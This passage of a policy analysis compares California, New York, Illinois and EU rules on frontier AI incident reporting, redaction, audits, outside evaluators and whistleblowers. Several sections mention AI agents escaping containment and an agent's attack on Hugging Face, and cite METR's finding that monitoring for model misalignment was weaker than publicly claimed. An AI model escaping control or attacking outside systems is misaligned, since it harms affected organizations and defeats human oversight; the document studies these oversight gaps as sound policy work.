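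SB 53 already covers some incidents during internal use, since developers must state in their reports whether an incident involved such use. Its larger gap is that it requires physical injury or catastrophic damage. OpenAI's proposed description would close that gap for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and would also cover some near misses because it includes the word "could". But it would not cover incidents in which an agent compromised only its own developer's systems, or in which someone stole a model's weights without accessing anyone else's data.

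Monitoring would also be expensive. OpenAI said its new safeguards for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would expand the definition of critical safety incidents to include the loss-of-control events of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident to the government, and one hour to alert an authority if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to disclose information about it.

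The bill would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The lower threshold alone would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable as a catastrophe, because nobody was reported hurt, but the separate provision on loss of control would have. A case like the three deaths from a pathogen described above would clearly qualify under the lower threshold.

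AB 1 would also require more developers to report, because it would cut the compute threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, subject to technical fixes, and lists individual OpenAI employees among its supporters. Senator Wiener also supports amending SB 53, which he wrote. He told CalMatters, which produced the Lost Coast Outpost article, that the risks had become "so much more tangible" since 2024.

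The legislature can begin advancing the bill in January 2027, but a federal law could still preempt it. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would override state rules on AI-model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### Near misses and false alarms

The best argument for wider reporting is that harmless incidents are far more common than harmful ones and often have the same causes. Suppose each escape by an AI agent had a 0.5% chance of injuring someone. After 80 independent escapes, there would still be about a 67% chance (0.995^80) that no one had been injured. Under a rule that required reports only of injuries, officials would most likely have received none, even though the developer had 80 opportunities to learn that its containment was weak. Reports of every escape would let officials notice the pattern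 before the first injury.

Wider reporting also makes it possible to compare incidents across companies. If models escaped from three companies through a similar weakness, each company might regard its own case as an isolated mistake. Only someone who saw all three reports could recognize the common problem and warn a fourth company.

Officials could receive more reports than they can read, because automated monitors make mistakes and developers run agents in enormous numbers. For example, a monitor that checked a million runs a month, caught all ten real escapes, and wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless runs would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about 1% would be real. If the law made the developer forward every alarm, Cal OES could easily miss the ten real escapes.

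A reasonable-belief standard avoids most of this, because a raw alarm is seldom enough to support such a belief and the developer can check it first. But a very short deadline, such as 24 hours, with a penalty for missing it, gives a company good reason to send whatever it has and correct it later. This is tolerable if the law then requires corrections, as the Code does with its four-weekly updates. It is riskier under SB 53's present rule, which lets developers decide whether to amend their reports.

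Ziosi treats how to sort incident information as one of the choices California must make early, and expects incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve. The same report concludes that the state must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law can serve both aims by setting different reporting rules for different kinds of incidents. It could require an individual report within days of an attack on an outside organization or a theft of weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. For minor escapes that the developer contained itself, periodic totals with a short account of the causes would probably be enough.

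In California, large developers could include those totals in the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that they already send to Cal OES. Under the EU's Code, companies report data on near misses connected to a serious incident, but have no separate duty to report other near misses. A near miss can, however, require a company to update its Model Report, so the AI Office may learn of it that way.

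Wider definitions could also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Every reporting deadline in these laws starts from what the developer discovers, believes or becomes aware of, so a company with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report than a careful one and appears safer in the statistics. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory monitoring would help with this, as does the Code's commitment to search for incidents. Officials will need to account for this problem when they read the first annual totals. If Cal OES records no critical safety incidents for 2026, the main reason will be that the year's events, including the attack on Hugging Face, fell outside the definition or went unreported.

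## Redaction, trade secrets and official confidentiality

A developer can redact information about a frontier model from a document before publishing it, and a government agency can keep the information it receives confidential.

### What a developer may redact

SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact the framework or transparency report that it publishes, but only where this is "necessary" for one of five purposes listed by the California Legislature:

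- protecting the developer's trade secrets;
- protecting its cybersecurity;
- protecting public safety;
- protecting the national security of the United States;
- complying with federal or state law.

The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty to describe applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". For example, a developer that removed a passage about a weakness in its biology filters might write only that the passage was sensitive for security reasons, because a fuller description could help attackers find the weakness.

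Trade secrets are probably the broadest ground for redaction. SB 53 does not define the term, but California's general trade-secrets statute covers information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Training methods and compute budgets could easily qualify. A bad safety result fits less easily, since it might embarrass the company without helping a competitor much. The trade-secret ground also makes SB 53 easier to defend in court, because xAI's argument that California's training-data law takes its trade secrets is much weaker against a law that lets developers withhold them.

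No agency has to approve a redaction. SB 53 gives nobody an express right to inspect the full text, and developers do not have to file a copy with Cal OES. The Attorney General could seek the text through ordinary legal process in an investigation or lawsuit, and the five-year rule makes it more likely that the text would still exist. But the Attorney General would first need a reason for suspicion, and a bland description of a redaction is unlikely to provide one. The act therefore gives no public body routine access to redacted evidence, which leaves a gap in the verification part of the approach that the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes.

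A developer can often avoid the redaction rules by leaving sensitive details out of its transparency report from the start. The report needs to contain only summaries, and the rules apply to information that the developer removes from a document, so it would have nothing to describe, justify or retain under them. For example, a report that named nine tests and blacked out two results would have to explain the gaps. One that summarized all nine results in a sentence might reveal less, but would not have to explain what it left out as long as the sentence was not misleading.

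### What officials keep confidential

California's Public Records Act generally lets anyone request state records, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits. The legislature justified this exemption by saying that the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets, although Cal OES must leave them out of its annual report.

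New York has similar exemptions, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management guidance. The two states differ more on what officials may do with the documents.

| Document | Limits on access within the receiving office | Where officials may send it |
|---|---|---|
| California incident report | None specific to these reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |
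| California internal-use summary | Only staff with a "specific need to know" | No express provision |
| New York incident report | None specific to these reports | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion |
| New York internal-use summary | Only staff authorized to know the information | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion |

SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES and the Attorney General share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but that provision does not list California's internal-use summaries. This could be a serious problem, because the summaries may be the state's only regular source of information about risks from unreleased models. The omission could be read as deliberate, requiring Cal OES to keep the summaries to itself. In that case, federal specialists in biological weapons might not see them, and even the Attorney General, who alone can enforce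 the act, might not either.

Cal OES could argue that because the need-to-know rule does not mention its own staff, it may share a summary with an outside official who needs it. That reading is more sensible, but an agency worried about leaking trade secrets might not rely on it. New York avoids the problem by letting its office send out both kinds of document and requiring it to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

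When sharing a report, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, while New York's office may choose whether to consider them. New York's exemption from public-records requests still applies after the office sends a report to another governmental entity. Neither state can control what a federal agency releases, but the federal Freedom of Information Act has its own exemption for confidential commercial information.

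New York may be able to share reports with California, but not the other way around. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" could well include Cal OES. California's "appropriate state agencies" more naturally means its own agencies, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could send a report to New York. A developer covered by both laws would have to report an incident to each state anyway, but officials who could compare the two reports might notice if one was more candid.

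In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. The article protects trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and public and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. They can still exchange information with one another and issue warnings. The Future of Life Institute explains, for example, that the AI Office must provide information about the underlying model if a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it. Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

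Members of the public can request Commission documents under the EU's general rules on access. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. SB 53's exemptions do not include a public-interest test.

### The redactions in METR's November 2026 assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

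SB 53's redaction rules did not apply to METR's assessment, because the law did not require Anthropic to publish it. The agreed terms were similar in one respect, though, since METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also found that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information, a difficulty that developers and readers will also face under SB 53.

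According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the remaining evidence came from benchmark scores, which implied that progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how METR analysed them. A reader with only that range cannot tell whether progress became slightly faster or nearly three times as fast, and has to trust METR's judgment that the hidden evidence supports an estimate of about two times.

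For forecasters, the redacted details about bottlenecks may be the greatest loss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists as one of METR's central conclusions that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Outside researchers therefore cannot check whether METR overlooked one.

A company can also change the impression a report gives by publishing a less detailed version. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2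 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Both details mattered for judging whether Anthropic's own warning system should have been triggered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned about the private wording only because an outside evaluator had read both versions.

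### The arguments for and against secrecy

Some secrecy is clearly justified. A report that explained which prompts get past a model's biology filters, or how to steal its weights, would help people who want to do those things. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for withholding some safety information, and adds that other information, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

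Commercial secrecy can also have a safety justification. If Anthropic published a method that doubled its rate of progress, competitors could adopt it, and everyone would have less time to make the resulting models safe. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the METR redactions partly by arguing that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But a company that cared only about keeping its lead could give the same reason, and outsiders who cannot see the redacted text have little way of telling which motive was decisive.

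The reason also arguably gives Anthropic a stronger case for withholding methods than for withholding measurements. A competitor can follow a description of a training technique. An estimate of how much faster research has become mostly shows the competitor where it stands, which may be commercially useful but is much harder to copy. However, a detailed measurement can sometimes reveal which method produced it.

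Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all. This is a good argument for tolerating redactions in voluntary work, since a company that could not protect its secrets might refuse access. It is weaker when the law requires disclosure, because the company cannot refuse. Mowshowitz also suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

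The main argument against secrecy is that people outside the company cannot test its claims or learn from its mistakes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. If this is right, a confidential audit cannot fully replace publication, because the auditor would be using methods that other researchers have had no chance to criticize.

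### Disclosure short of publication

A dispute in Britain concerns whether a company should give a public body information that it will not publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. The company refused on 4 December 2026. White's letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) repeated that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. The letter accepted that withholding the information made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

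In a reply of the same title (2026), Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a case against publication does not rule out confidential disclosure to a committee. This is persuasive against Anthropic's stated reason, since competitors would learn nothing from a document that stayed confidential. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, and a committee of politicians may be less well equipped than a specialist regulator to protect technical secrets.

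The EU's Code of Practice already adopts a version of this solution, in which the AI Office receives the full Model Report and the public gets at most a summary. This is better than redaction without inspection because officials can see the evidence and Article 78 protects legitimate secrets. But the public has to trust the officials' judgment as well as the company's, and Cotra's objection still applies unless enough of the evidence and methods becomes public for other researchers to examine.

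An outside evaluator can also check a company's redactions. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review in March 2026 that covered the redactions in the public version. Readers could then learn something about the missing material from a source other than Anthropic.

The value of such a review depends on who controls its publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but redacted nothing. A veto is worse for readers than a redaction, because they may never learn that the vetoed review existed. Even without a veto, an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be cautious. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticize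 redactions could affect its future access to companies.

California could improve its system without much added burden by giving Cal OES or the Attorney General a right to inspect redacted passages, since developers must already keep the text. Officials could check a random sample. If a company made 20 redactions and five were unjustified, an official who checked four at random would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the five. The state could publish its conclusion about each redaction they reviewed without revealing the contents.

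Redactions could also expire. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted information for five years but does not require them to ever publish it. AI companies' trade secrets lose value quickly, because the companies replace their best models within months. The law could therefore require publication after two years unless the developer justified the redaction again. Redactions for public safety would need to last longer, because a technique that defeats one model's filters may also work on its successors.

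## Independent audits, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

The developer of a closed model decides which tests to run, how to describe the results and what to redact, so readers of its disclosures also need a source it does not control. Much of what the public knows about the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 comes from the companies' voluntary reports, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out, and OpenAI gave California's investigators a count about three times as high as its public one. A company can also fail to notice what its models are doing, as OpenAI apparently did during the Hugging Face attack.

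An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, an outside evaluator can test the model or the company's evidence about it, and an employee may have information missing from the company's documents.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Act requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed is more modest than the shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes.

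The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists.

No state body licenses the auditors or approves a developer's choice of auditor. The Act does not define "financial interest", so a firm that earns consulting fees from a developer might argue that it can still audit that developer. A developer that disliked one year's findings could hire a different auditor the next year.

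The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test a model or interview staff, though an auditor could argue that the audit requires both.

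The auditor tests for compliance rather than safety. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) opens by calling these "safety audits of frontier AI models", but its detailed account correctly describes an audit of compliance with the framework requirements. If a developer's framework promises a test for help with biological weapons before each release, the auditor would check that the company ran the test and acted on the result as promised. The auditor is not required to assess whether the test was any good, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

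The audit also covers only one section of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk, misleading statements and redactions. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor need not check whether the company reported each incident to the state on time. The auditor might still examine how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to address this.

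Including redactions in the audit is useful because the auditor can read the hidden text and judge whether each redaction was justified, which nobody in California can routinely do.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority. The auditor must also describe the method used and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

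Even if officials ask for the audit report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version, which is no more than the public gets. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps through a lawsuit. If an auditor found that a company had skipped a promised test, the Attorney General would probably learn of the failure but might not see the details needed to judge how serious it was.

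The first reports may also take a while to appear. The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor annually but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company that hired one in December 2028 would arguably comply, and its report might not come out until well into 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins.

The delay at least gives auditors time to prepare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the AI safety community has roughly a year and a half from enactment to build the necessary expertise. Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

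Few people understand both frontier models and the rules for them, and those people change jobs. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, which recommends that California strengthen its system of evaluation, lists its contributors' later employers. Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, Michael Chen to Cal OES, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, to OpenAI. There is no suggestion of wrongdoing, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. The Illinois rules on conflicts of interest do not specifically address future employment.

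### California, New York and AB 1

Advocates sought mandatory audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law requires them. Developers in both states must instead describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risk, and state in each transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved. Illinois will also require the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, to make the claims easier to verify.

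The difference could matter if Congress passes a federal law. All three states let a developer follow equivalent federal incident-reporting rules, but Illinois does so only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes it as a framework for independent third-party assessments of the risks of AI systems. The law adds a new chapter to the Government Code and does not amend SB 53.

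Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would place state-assigned evaluators inside every large frontier developer, so a developer could not choose a lenient evaluator or replace a strict one. The bill would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, so evaluators could examine the assessments before a model reached the public. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, might examine an assessment a year after the model's release.

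AB 1 would also change which companies count as large, replacing SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue with one of more than $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development. This would bring in a start-up that has almost no revenue but has raised enough money to train a frontier model.

Having the state assign evaluators also has drawbacks. California would have to recruit and retain people whom AI companies also want to hire, and each additional person with inside access increases the risk of leaks. An evaluator who works with a company's staff for years may also come to share their assumptions, though the state could limit this by rotating evaluators between companies.

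Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is a sponsor of the bill, and Mowshowitz reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Newsweek reports that a companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing resources between research, customers and reducing risk, subject to independent verification. An auditor can verify these figures from records, which is much easier than verifying a claim that a model is safe.

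### External evaluation under the EU's Code

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model for each systemic risk before putting it on the market, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The signatory must give them adequate access, information, time and resources.

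The Code makes two exceptions. The first covers a model that, for the risk in question, is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that the company has already assessed and whose risks it has reasonable grounds to consider acceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would increase the risk. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship seldom would, because developers usually release flagships to offer greater capabilities.

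The second exception applies if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company can then proceed without outside testing, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is realistic for risks that few people know how to test. But a company could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered too little time or access, so it is worthwhile for the AI Office to ask how attractive the terms were.

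After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, to the models' written reasoning where it exists, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. The last of these lets evaluators see what the model could do if someone defeated its filters. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models also applies.

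In both cases, the developer still chooses the evaluators who do the routine checking. The AI Act also gives the Commission its own power to evaluate models.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026 the two companies had voluntarily gone further than American law required. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

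OpenAI followed in mid-November, when it reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

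| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider examines | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with one section of the Act | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy within 30 days |
| EU Code, before release | The developer | The model, for each systemic risk | The developer gives the AI Office any available report, if confidentiality permits |
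| EU Code, after release | The developer | The model, including versions with the fewest safeguards | The evaluator; the developer can normally impose a delay of up to 30 business days |
| METR at Anthropic | The two organizations, by agreement | The company's work, with employee-like access for six people | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | An agreed scope | The assessor, subject to redactions and requests for delay |

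The comparison with bank examiners is too favorable to Anthropic, because a bank cannot refuse examiners, whereas METR and OpenAI's assessors depend on agreements that a company could choose not to renew. The redactions in METR's November assessment also show how much evidence a company can remove even when it cannot stop publication.

Even so, these arrangements give outsiders access that no state law would guarantee them before AB 1. Evaluators who can read internal messages and speak to engineers may notice problems that planned tests would miss. OpenAI's choice of four organizations with different methods is also sensible, because Goodfire's tools might detect something in a model's internal activity that Apollo's behavioral tests missed. How well this works will depend on whether the agreed scopes let each assessor pursue unexpected findings.

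### METR's October review of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can assess a company's safety claims using evidence that the public cannot see, as METR did in its review of 20 October 2026. Anthropic had argued in its risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the possibility that its models might pursue aims the company did not intend. METR reviewed that argument and the evidence behind it, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

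METR's best guess was that Anthropic's low estimate of the risk was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe of this kind, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind the estimate would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

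Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion, but the reasons behind it matter more, because limited ability no longer holds as a reason once models improve enough. If a later model could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic would have to rely on the safeguards and monitoring that METR found less convincing. That point may not be far off, since Anthropic had already released newer models by the time METR published its review of the July ones.

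An Illinois audit would probably not have produced this criticism. An auditor could have reported substantial compliance after confirming that Anthropic made the assessment its framework called for, published a summary and justified its redactions. METR asked whether the evidence was strong enough to support the conclusion. Regulators need to know both whether a developer complied and whether its evidence supports its conclusions, but the only American audit duty enacted so far covers only compliance.

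METR's review is limited because a small group judged evidence that readers could see only in part, and because Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR's verdict was still unflattering, which is some evidence that the veto power did not deter it from criticism.

### Whom SB 53 protects

Employees may know about problems that an outside auditor or evaluator would not think to ask about, so SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code. The main section, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects "covered employees", meaning only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify. Contractors, and engineers who train models but have no responsibility for their risks, do not appear to qualify.

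Under SB 53, covered employees may report a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its work creates a catastrophic risk serious and definite enough to endanger the public. The developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports, or punish an employee for making one.

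This list omits Cal OES, though it receives the incident reports and is the office most likely to notice a false one. The section also does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation of law to the government. Because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a company to break its own framework, an ordinary engineer who reported such a breach would have some protection. But an engineer who reported a grave danger that broke no law might have none. This gap could matter a good deal, because SB 53 prohibits very little dangerous conduct as such.

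Large developers must also provide an internal channel for covered employees to report concerns anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any who are accused in the report. Anonymity may be hard to preserve, since the details of a complaint can identify its author in a small team.

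The burden of proof favors the employee. Suppose a safety researcher tells the Attorney General in March that the company skipped a promised test, and the company dismisses her in April for poor performance. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. If she wins, the court can award her attorney's fees. It can also order temporary relief before the trial, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. The company cannot suspend that relief by appealing.

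These remedies are strong but cover a small group of people. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also objects that the law bans restrictive agreements, which the industry has a record of using, only when they stop covered employees from making a disclosure.

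A narrow definition adds little protection for companies' legitimate secrets, because the section already limits who can receive a disclosure and does not allow an employee to go to the press or a competitor. It also excludes an engineer who wants to speak confidentially to the Attorney General, which may keep a warning from reaching the state. One argument for the narrow definition is that safety staff are the most likely to understand a catastrophic risk. AB 1 would strengthen the whistleblower rules, though Bauer-Kahan's summary does not specify how.

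### Illinois and the EU

Illinois uses California's definition of a covered employee but adds its emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of disclosures. Its rules on notices and anonymous channels are almost identical to California's and apply from 1 January 2027. The enforcement provisions are much weaker. The section lacks California's rules on the burden of proof, attorney's fees and temporary relief. The Act also sets no civil penalty for retaliation and gives individuals no right to sue. A dismissed employee would have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves intact.

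The Illinois Act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but some employees might not want to rely on that. New York removed the whistleblower provisions from the RAISE Act before it became law.

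The EU protects many more people. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive covers contractors, trainees, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, if they learned of the violation through work and had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They may report internally or go straight to an authority, and the AI Office has had a secure channel for such reports since November 2025. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If someone is harmed after reporting a violation, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

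The EU Whistleblower Directive covers reports of legal violations, not of dangers in general. This limit matters less in the EU than in California, because the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger is likely to be a violation. A larger problem is that the directive takes effect through the national laws of EU member states, while most of the staff who build the leading models work in the United States. It is doubtful how much those laws could help an employee fired in San Francisco. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly compensates for this. Its signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and it lists not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks as one sign of such a culture.

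### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more specific reason.

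The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

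Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have a legitimate reason to speak to an evaluator and still share something the company had a legitimate reason to protect. Without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed, outsiders cannot tell whether the company enforced a reasonable rule or used one as a pretext.

SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is correct. They probably count as covered employees, but METR and other AI companies are not among the act's permitted recipients of disclosures. The researchers would have to show that a protected disclosure, such as a warning to a manager about a catastrophic risk, contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Chan's report does not describe a protected disclosure.

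The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, this also hampers the embedded assessors OpenAI announced a month later, because evaluators inside a company learn much of what they know by talking to staff. California could reduce this risk by adding evaluators under contract with the developer to the list of protected recipients. Those evaluators already have duties of confidentiality, so employees could speak to them frankly without making the company's secrets public.

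## How the EU and the states demand information and punish violations

Outside evaluators and employees can alert an authority to a problem, but the authority then has to investigate and make the company respond. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, order changes and fine the company without suing it. In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue a developer to enforce the law.

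### From informal questions to formal requests

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on "technical compliance dialogues" with companies since 2025. The office expects these dialogues to intensify now that it has formal powers, which it plans to use when talks are not enough.

Talks can be slow when an authority cannot compel an answer. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

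Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to formally request, under Article 91 of the AI Act, the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information the Commission needs. It can fine a provider for ignoring the request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the provider has broken no other rule.

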